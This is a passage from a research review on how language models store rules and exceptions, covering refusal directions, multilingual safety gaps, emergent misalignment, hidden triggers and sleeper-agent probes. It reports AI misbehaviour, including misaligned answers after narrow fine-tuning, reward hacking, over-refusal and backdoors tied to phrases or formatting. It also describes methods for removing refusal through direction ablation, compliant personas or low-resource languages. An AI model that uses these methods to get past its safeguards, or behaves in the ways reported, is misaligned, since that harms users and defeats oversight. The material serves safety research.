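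Strengthening the feature that responded most clearly to *-ed* did not make the model write "goed". When the feature was removed, the model could still write past tenses but was slightly worse at understanding them. The feature seems to be involved in reading the suffix but not in producing it. Blackwell also switched off components one at a time and found none that affected only regular or only irregular verbs.

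For the third post, Blackwell used an optimiser to find the direction that best produced "goed". The direction worked on every verb left out of the search, so such a direction exists despite the earlier failures. But this doesn't show that the model normally uses it, since steering often works where readout fails.

### Starting and continuing a recitation

Passages that a model can recite word for word are the closest thing to pure lookup in ordinary models. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words.

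Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied two steps in such a recitation separately. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small model, continued perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened the opening of each passage until the model diverged from the original. At that point, a single token determines whether the model recites the original. The researchers looked separately for the connections that make the model produce this token and those that keep it reciting afterwards.

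In both cases, 5% or fewer of the model's connections were enough. The connections that start a recitation could also continue one, but some connections could only continue it. The connections that prevent recitation also worked on computer code, emails and web pages, while those that cause it were more specific to one kind of text. This resembles a backdoor in which a particular trigger leads to a more general response, and it suggests that the response may be easier to detect than the trigger.

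Many of the passages are formulaic, however, so a perfect match with the training text doesn't prove that the model memorised it. One passage reads "is a Polish weightlifter. He competed", and a model could predict much of that without having memorised the article.

Memorised material can also become more general later, so a stored response doesn't always stay tied to the input the model learned it with. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned 100 facts per relation by rote, with a special token in place of a normal question. The researchers then trained it on ordinary English questions about 50 of those facts and asked similar questions about the rest. The paper reports that models can generalise over facts learned this way, though recall failed in other languages when the names were different.

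### Weights that many examples share

Jack Merullo, who led the study of how often facts appear in training data, has also tried to separate memorising weights from general ones. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the fact that changing a weight affects some examples more than others. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. If we change the weights by a small amount t in some direction, and the loss is at a minimum, it rises by about

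½ × curvature × t²

Suppose there are 1,000 training passages. One direction in the weights is useful for all of them and has a curvature of 2 for each, so its average curvature is 2. Another direction matters only for a single memorised passage. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. The memorised passage is much more sensitive to changes in the weights than the others, but its direction looks almost flat on average. Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for memorisation in the directions with the lowest average curvature.

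They couldn't calculate the curvature of every direction in a large model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, it needs the vectors that enter the matrix and the gradients of the loss at its output. The method finds the main directions among the inputs, with strengths μⱼ, and among the gradients, with strengths λᵢ. Each pair of directions defines one component of the matrix:

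curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

A component scores high if the model often uses it and the loss is sensitive to what it does. In three layers of OLMo-2-7B, the researchers kept just enough of the highest-scoring components to account for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. This table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on the reported tasks.

| Task | Performance kept |
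|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one test of logical reasoning, the model applies rules given in the prompt for an invented language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) provides separate evidence that such tasks don't depend on memorised text. In one of its tasks, the rule consists of about 17 instructions, and a search of eight training collections found a match for a paraphrase of only one of them. Short word sequences in those collections did not predict the correct answers either. But applying a rule stated in the prompt is different from learning one during training, as a model must do for the past tense.

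The edit damaged rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Linear maps also work well for largest cities and badly for chief executives. A common fact may be as arbitrary as a rare one and still depend on weights shared with many other examples.

Mathematics is the hardest case to classify as either rules or memory. Addition follows a clear rule, but after the edit the model set up a problem correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises sums or calculates them with narrowly used weights. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, because low curvature shows only that few examples depend on a component, not whether the component follows a rule.

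They also tested image classifiers, where they could choose the exceptions in advance. They trained a model on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could only memorise. Before the edit, the model gave the random label for 81.6% of the randomly labelled photographs and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. This is overregularization again, because the edit weakened the model's memory of the exceptions and it applied the general pattern to them instead.

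The words-and-rules theory predicts this result, but a single network would also produce it if the exceptions depended on less widely used weights. Two separate mechanisms would be expected to split the tasks into two groups. The only large gap in the table is between recitation and everything else, and Merullo and colleagues chose the edit's strength and location partly by how well it suppressed recitation. The other tasks form a fairly smooth range. The memorised and ordinary texts also used many of the same components. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text.

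A continuum within one network therefore seems the best description for now, although none of these tasks compares regular verbs with irregular ones. The direction for *a* and *an* is also consistent with a continuum. It divides words cleanly into two classes, but the models had to learn at least some of the words in each class separately.

### Scoring single examples

Wu and colleagues' leave-one-out measure of irregularity would require training a new model for every example in a language model's training data. Measuring curvature instead takes less computation. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work by Garg and colleagues and by Ravikumar and colleagues, who measured curvature separately for each training example. The score can be the curvature in the example's sharpest direction or the sum over all directions. A high score means that a small change to the weights would spoil the model's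 answer, which is typical of a memorised exception.

A developer could use such a score to look for suspicious examples in a training set. It would be less useful for finding a hidden trigger in a finished model, because someone needs the example to score it. The average over ordinary text might help more, since weights that serve only a rare trigger should look flat. An edit like Merullo and colleagues' could then remove those weights without anyone knowing the trigger. Merullo and colleagues tested theirs on recited text, though, and a planted backdoor may behave differently.

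One reason is that developers and attackers usually add such behaviours through brief, narrow training. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines what happens to them when training on general text resumes. In Pythia-70M, the more the added training had concentrated on narrow data, the more curvature contributed to the model forgetting what it had learned. Safety training can also be narrow, so a model's refusals may be as fragile as the behaviours they are meant to prevent.

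## Harmfulness and refusal, 2024 to 2026

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly after pretraining, when developers train them to act as assistants. Early evidence suggested that models encode refusal like a regular rule, although this training covers a limited set of requests and could have produced a list of memorised cases. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

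They found the direction by subtracting one average from another:

r = (average h over harmful requests) − (average h over harmless requests)

Here h is the hidden state at one of the tokens the chat format places between the user's request and the model's reply. Averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests cancels most of what is specific to any one request. If the harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), and only the first number would help distinguish them. Arditi and colleagues calculated r at every layer and at each of these tokens, then used 32 more requests of each kind to choose the most effective version.

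To check that the models use this direction, the researchers ablated it. The models then refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

The test requests were new, so the direction generalises somewhat like the -ed rule, at least to requests from similar collections. But the models normally refuse nearly all the harmful requests in these collections and answer the harmless ones. The direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or anything else that differs between the two sets.

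### Harm and refusal come apart

Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied cases where models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) reports that they found hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, regardless of the model's response, and by refusal at the token that ends the user's turn. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse.

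The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted both directions from Llama-3.1-8B using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. The separation between harm and refusal appeared in all five model families tested.

Chua and colleagues also examined hidden states while the models were writing their answers. For some disguised requests, the harm score was low on the prompt but rose once the model began a harmful answer. A monitor that reads both the prompt and the answer could catch such cases. However, the score may simply reflect harmful words already in the answer, which an ordinary text filter could also detect.

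If harm and refusal are separate, strengthening the connection between them should help models refuse harmful requests. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two models so that the harm and refusal directions both respond to harmful inputs. The average success rate of attempts to get round refusal fell by a factor of about 4.7, and the models did not refuse harmless requests more often. However, the fine-tuning also trained the models directly to refuse, so the stronger connection may not account for all of the improvement.

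A model may also compute a refusal without expressing it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that activating a compliant persona reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Strengthening the refusal direction in an early layer made almost no difference, but strengthening it in later layers raised the rate to between 43% and 66%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks refusal at a late stage. However, 56% of the model's replies under this persona were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, which weakens the evidence.

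### One kind of harm or 55

People use the word "harmful" for requests as different as racial abuse and tax fraud. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. If the model stored these harms as unrelated cases, the probe directions would be expected to point in different ways.

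The experiment's design could have produced much of this apparently strong evidence for one shared concept. Every probe learned to tell 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless ones, and the harmless ones always came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Any trait that distinguishes Alpaca's prompts from the harmful ones would push all 55 probes in the same direction.

The probes' accuracy averaged 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same sources. Shah and colleagues then combined the probes and tested them on 100 mathematics problems and 100 harmful requests from another collection. Accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and was higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. They also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still accurate, so harm seems to be spread over more than one direction.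 By contrast, when Kim and Lee removed the direction for *a* and *an*, a new classifier did no better than chance.

Refusal has several directions too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 directions from each of three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some came from harmful requests, others from requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and one from harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

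Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, but the refusals differed in style. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. A sparse autoencoder revealed a core of features shared across the categories and a larger set tied to particular styles or topics. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes related work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

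Refusal therefore looks quasi-regular, and a monitor trained on one kind of refusal should pick up some of the others, but less reliably.

### Harmful requests in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) learned a harmfulness direction in some languages and tested it in others. This is the nearest thing to a wug test for harm so far. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, have more than 1% each. The six low-resource languages, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, have less than 0.1% each. The other seven fall in between.

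For each language, the researchers tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, machine-translated from English. The table shows how often the models refused the harmful ones.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

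The lowest figure for a single language was 4.4%, for Qwen in Amharic. Either the models don't detect harm in these languages, or they detect it but don't refuse.

Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from hidden states at the final token, pooling the ten high-resource languages. Ablating this direction reduced refusal in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction does affect refusal. They then used it to score requests in the other 13 languages. AUROC was above 0.85 for most of these languages and far above chance for all of them, including those in which the models rarely refused.

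High AUROC and low refusal can occur together because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the scores in Swahili are about 4 and −2, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is perfect, but the model refuses none of the harmful requests because they all score below 5. The real scores overlap more than this, but the average score of harmful requests fell in low-resource languages in all three models. Adding the direction restored refusal in many cases, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

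A lower score doesn't explain every failure to refuse. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the high-resource directions, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and added the direction whenever the classifier flagged a request. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse. The figure was 50% for Llama but only 6% for Gemma, where the classifier had missed most of them.

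Together, the results suggest that the models have a concept of harm that covers many languages, but that the link from this concept to refusal is less reliable. Similarly, a child may understand *walked* but sometimes say "walk" for the past, because knowing a pattern that extends to new cases is not enough to use it consistently in speech.

A failure to refuse is not always a harmful answer, because the automatic judge's instructions were to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. The models were also very weak in some of these languages. They scored 23% to 35% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing gives 25%. Some of the missing refusals may therefore come from a general inability to respond sensibly.

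The direction may not represent harm, either. Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction, but they measured it at the final token, close to where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. The apparent harm signal without refusal could be a refusal signal too weak to make the model refuse. This matters less for a monitor than for the theory, because a weak refusal signal would also reveal harmful requests.

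Most of the requests were new only in their language. Aziz and colleagues partly addressed this by using two other collections of harmful requests, one translated by native speakers and the other including risks specific to Indonesia. Gemma's best classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests) of 0.93 and 0.90 on these collections, but Llama's had only 0.77 and 0.71. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, where the wording is less obviously dangerous than in requests about weapons.

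### What refusal depends on in four models

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026), Reblitz-Richardson studied how much of what a model represents about right and wrong affects its refusals, and found that the answer differed among the four models tested. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. One of the paper's illustrations pairs a request for help embezzling an employer's funds with a request for help handling them honestly.

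Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal activity from one request in each pair into the other, using only the main directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The table shows the effect of this partial copy on the model's moral judgment and on refusal, as a share of the effect of copying all the activity.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
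|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Judgment kept shifting as more moral directions were added, but the shift in refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect. A single harm direction, much of which lies outside the moral ones, reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. However, the gap between judgment and refusal is uncertain with so few pairs, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero.

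Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest exception. Copying the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, whereas copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for harm alone, but the result was inconclusive because there were only 19 pairs. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers, refusal was closely aligned with harm, but Reblitz-Richardson has not yet tested this by copying directions.

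OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each direction formed. The moral directions had a similarity of 0.87 to their final pretraining form after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction came almost entirely from later training, and its similarity to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model was only 0.155. If other models develop in the same way, this would explain why harm can be readable in a language where refusal fails, because the broad concept comes from far more text than its link to refusal does.

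### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A conversation can approach a harmful goal gradually, so that no single message looks dangerous. Husieva and Alvarez tested whether a direction learned from single requests still works in such conversations. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three automated methods of leading a conversation towards a goal. For training, they took 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic, and made 20 attempts of up to ten turns at each goal. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

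The directions separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones. They worked best when the model's input was the whole conversation, and generally less well when it was only the latest message. So a monitor that scores messages one at a time could miss harm that is detectable in the hidden state for the full conversation.

The three methods of leading the conversation gave directions with low to moderate similarity. A direction from one method usually worked to some extent on the others, but it worked best on the method it came from. This resembles families of irregular verbs, where knowing *sing* helps with *ring* but not with *go*. Husieva and Alvarez also compared conversations that ended in a harmful answer with those that didn't, and found that the resulting direction aligned only weakly with harmfulness. They conclude that these conversations get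 harmful answers without hiding the harm from the model.

The study's design can't fully support that conclusion. The analysis is correlational, and later turns may state the harmful goal more openly. Unlike the training goals, the test goals were not matched by topic. One harmless goal is to learn why Napoleon invaded Russia, which differs from a request for a phishing message in many ways besides harmfulness. Some of the harmful labels are also debatable, such as the one for a request to learn a breathing technique that causes light-headedness.

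### Is over-refusal like "goed"?

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process, because *kill* often appears in harmful requests, seems to overregularize, as a child does when saying "goed". Such errors are now uncommon in ordinary use, at least in English. On Aziz and colleagues' benchmark, the three models refused only 0.4% to 2.0% of harmless English requests. But few of these everyday requests look harmful, so the results are weak evidence of how often the models refuse harmless requests that do.

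If over-refusal is like "goed", the mechanism that produces correct refusals should also produce the mistaken ones. Joad and colleagues' results fit this. They steered Gemma-2-9B along each of their 11 directions on a test set where the model had originally refused half the harmful and half the harmless requests. Refusal rose to 92–100% for harmful requests and 93–100% for harmless ones. The direction derived from harmless requests that sound dangerous had the same effect as the rest. The model refused almost everything at these steering strengths, which hides any differences between the directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths.

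In Reblitz-Richardson's work on GPT-OSS, the pattern spread to harmless cases. The model refused all seven harmless requests when its reasoning began with an argument that the request was harmful.

Resemblance to harmful requests doesn't explain every refusal of a harmless one. According to Husieva and Alvarez's summary, Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse requests that their hidden states represent as harmless, so the error must arise after that representation forms. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests and 43.5% of harmful ones. Refusal there barely depends on whether a request is harmful, so resemblance to harmful requests can't be the main cause.

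More fundamentally, it is unclear whether answering or refusing is the dominant pattern. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so answering is presumably the common response and refusing the exception. If so, answering a harmful request, as Qwen usually did in Amharic, is the closer parallel to "goed". The Spanish verb experiments partly support this reading, since those networks treated whichever pattern was more common in training as the rule. Over-refusal would then be more like a child saying "I truck myself" for *tricked*, which extends an exceptional pattern too far.

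Both errors can occur in the same model, and which one it makes may depend on which examples were common in its safety training. Researchers could test this by varying the share of harmful requests in that training and measuring both errors as it proceeds. A temporary rise in over-refusal followed by recovery would more closely match the U-shaped learning seen in children.

### Danger or wording

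A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may reflect how the requests are written. Collections of harmful requests contain many blunt commands, such as "Write a tutorial on", while harmless collections may have more questions or a different tone. The difference between the two sets' mean activations includes these differences in style as well as any difference in danger. A similar objection applies to deception probes.

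The data sets are some cause for concern. Arditi et al. and Aziz et al. both took their harmful requests from safety-testing collections and their harmless ones from Alpaca. Shah et al. found *say*, *top* and *stopped* among the words that scored highest on their probes. On the weapons probe, *the* scored higher (0.94) than *terrorism* (0.88).

Harm scores can also depend on punctuation or the choice of final word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the last token of the instruction explained the scores from harm directions in 71 of 75 separate pretraining runs. A probe that reads the hidden state at that token may therefore respond partly to whether a request ends in a full stop. After correction for the last token, harm scores still had an average correlation of 0.74 across models trained in the same way, so they contain some other consistent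 signal, though that signal is not necessarily danger.

Evidence from other languages makes an explanation based only on particular words less likely, because translation replaces nearly all of them. This evidence includes the 23-language study and *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026), which reports that safe and unsafe concepts separate along one direction, in tests that covered 16 languages other than English. But a command about weapons keeps its tone and topic when translated into Swahili, so translation can't rule those out as the explanation.

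Matched requests are a better test. Reblitz-Richardson copied the harm direction between paired requests with similar wording, and this still shifted OLMo's leaning towards refusal. A difference between commands and questions can't produce that result. Husieva and Alvarez's topic-matched training pairs also reduce the problem, although their test goals bring some of it back.

Reblitz-Richardson also wrote requests that keep much the same form while the intention becomes more harmful, from planning a household budget to laundering money. OLMo refused no more than about 17% of them even at the most serious level, which suggests that its refusals depend heavily on openly harmful wording. Llama refused nine out of ten requests with harmful intent. Harm directions may therefore depend on wording to different degrees in different models, and a safety team would need to check its own model with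 matched requests.

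## General misalignment and narrow triggers, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of examples of bad medical advice. The chatbot could learn an exception, giving bad advice about medicine and behaving well otherwise, or it could learn to behave badly in general. The examples fit both equally well, because all of them are about medicine.

Models often learn something closer to the general pattern. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts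 or gave dangerous medical advice.

In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on these examples passed the original tests. So the code alone doesn't explain the effect, and it seems to matter whether the code harms the person who asked for it.

Turner and colleagues (2025) got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on these datasets, then tested them on 168 prompts from other domains. An automatic judge rated 27% to 35% of the answers as coherent but misaligned. Most answers were still acceptable, so the bad behaviour extends to new topics less consistently than -ed extends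 to new verbs in adult English.

A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in what models learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

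If different kinds of bad training teach the same general disposition, they should change a model's hidden states in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this by computing a misalignment direction, a difference between average hidden states, for models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosine similarity between these directions was mostly above 0.8.

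Haseeb and Tahir asked whether misaligned models also depend on the same components. In each of their three models, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the hidden state along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads before fine-tuning. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

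| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. This is good evidence that the three models misbehave through partly shared components, although the test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed the directions only from example answers written by the medical model, which may have made the models look more alike.

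All three datasets consist of advice, and the similarity is much weaker for data in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the medical advice as computer code with the same content, the resulting direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original direction.

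Ablation confirmed that the directions are not interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased it to 15.3%. A monitor built from one misaligned model could therefore fail on another, even when both started as the same model.

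### How far the bad behaviour spreads

Li and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour on a prompt depends on how closely the prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured the distance from the training prompts, using hidden states from before the fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity (h, average h over the training prompts)

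Prompts farther from the training data received less harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the best layer, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. However, they found the relationship at many layers.

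Open-endedness is another possible explanation for the result on the advice datasets, because open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data and also leave more room for a harmful answer. It doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where closer prompts did not tend to be more open-ended.

A fully general disposition should not weaken with distance. To see what one might look like, Li and colleagues instructed four models to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08, compared with −0.75 when they fine-tuned the same models on insecure code. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so the averages make the comparison look cleaner than it is.

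Pinker's evidence for a rule was that people add *-ed* even to verbs unlike any they know, such as *ploamph*. Emergent misalignment extends well beyond the training examples, but mostly by resemblance to them, so by that standard it is more like the irregular *splung* than the regular *walked*.

The format of the data affects resemblance too. Li and colleagues rewrote three fine-tuning datasets, turning advice or chat into code and insecure code into advice. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and no harmful advice. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

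### Is the general solution easier to learn?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model broadly misaligned is easier than confining the misalignment to one task. If so, models learn the general pattern more easily than the exception, even when the training data contain only the exception. One possible reason, also seen in Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network, is that learning an exception requires adjusting weights without changing the outputs for similar inputs.

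*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that earlier safety training may have created directions that support good behaviour in many domains at once. Fine-tuning that suppresses these directions for code would then weaken good behaviour in other domains too. The model could therefore become broadly misaligned without learning a general pattern of bad behaviour.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offer independent evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and compared each model's error on its training data with how harmless its answers to 24 unrelated questions were. In general, the better a model fitted its narrow data, the less harmless its other answers were.

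Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning rate in two ways, hoping to find a solution that fitted the data equally well but left other behaviour intact. Neither produced a clear improvement. They acknowledge that the new schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions, so a good narrow solution could still exist.

How far misbehaviour spreads may also depend on how well the model knew the task beforehand. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers taught a model to do six artificial tasks properly, each set in five domains, then retrained it to misbehave on one task in one domain. The misbehaviour spread further to the other domains when the model had originally learned the task well. This fits the idea that misbehaviour spreads through knowledge the domains already share, but six tasks are too few to settle it.

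Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the training answers differed in length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature, so one fixed direction may not be enough to detect misalignment.

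### Misalignment that depends on context

Misalignment can also arise by accident, without a deliberately bad dataset like those above. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied models that learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, during the company's production training, and found that the models became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues note that after further training on human feedback, one model's misalignment depended on the context.

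Dubiński and colleagues produced the same kind of dependence by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

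Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%.

These models misbehave only under a narrow, irregular condition, but the misbehaviour extends to new questions. The training data contained poisonous fish recipes, but the model's bad answers on maritime topics were not about recipes. A safety team that tests only ordinary prompts would not detect the problem.

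Models can learn to confine bad behaviour to a trigger even when their training data contains no harmless examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on bad medical advice, which always followed an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. When later asked general questions, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without it.

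The separation was less clean for financial advice. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the instruction and 16% without it. Saxena suggests that bad financial advice is harder to isolate because ideas such as risk and investment are so widespread in a model's general knowledge.

Saxena also reworded the triggers. With the formatting instruction, the rate in Qwen fell from 21.8% for the original wording to 11.2% and 10.0% for two paraphrases. Another model learned to misbehave when told to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". "It quacks like a duck" worked at least as well, with a rate of 23.8% compared with 17.5% for the original phrase. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of a trigger, but they could have been responding to particular words, because both paraphrases kept the two tags and all the other phrases kept the word "duck".

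Dubiński and colleagues found a trigger whose effect is hard to explain by its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions as Hitler would, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every example. Developers use this technique, inoculation prompting, to stop a model from showing the trained behaviour when the instruction is absent. It mostly worked, but the persona returned at substantial rates when the instruction was instead "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

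Similarity between hidden states may explain this better than similarity between texts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a suppressed behaviour is more likely to return when a prompt produces activations like those from the original instruction. A prompt and its opposite could easily produce similar activations, since they share a topic and most of their words.

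### Probes for sleeper agents

A trigger in the strict sense is the closest parallel to a memorised exception such as *went*. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether linear probes could detect the effect of such triggers in sleeper agents, which are models with a planted backdoor that behave well until the trigger appears.

The probe was built without the triggers or any examples of the bad behaviour. Its training data were generic pairs of exchanges in which a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The direction is again a difference of means, this time between the "yes" and "no" exchanges, and the projection of a new hidden state on it serves as a warning score. AUROC was above 0.99, and the same kind of pairs worked for several base models and triggers. The arbitrary triggers apparently produce an internal state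 that other dangerous situations also produce. Probes for lying rely on a similar assumption, that one contrast will generalise to cases nobody has listed.

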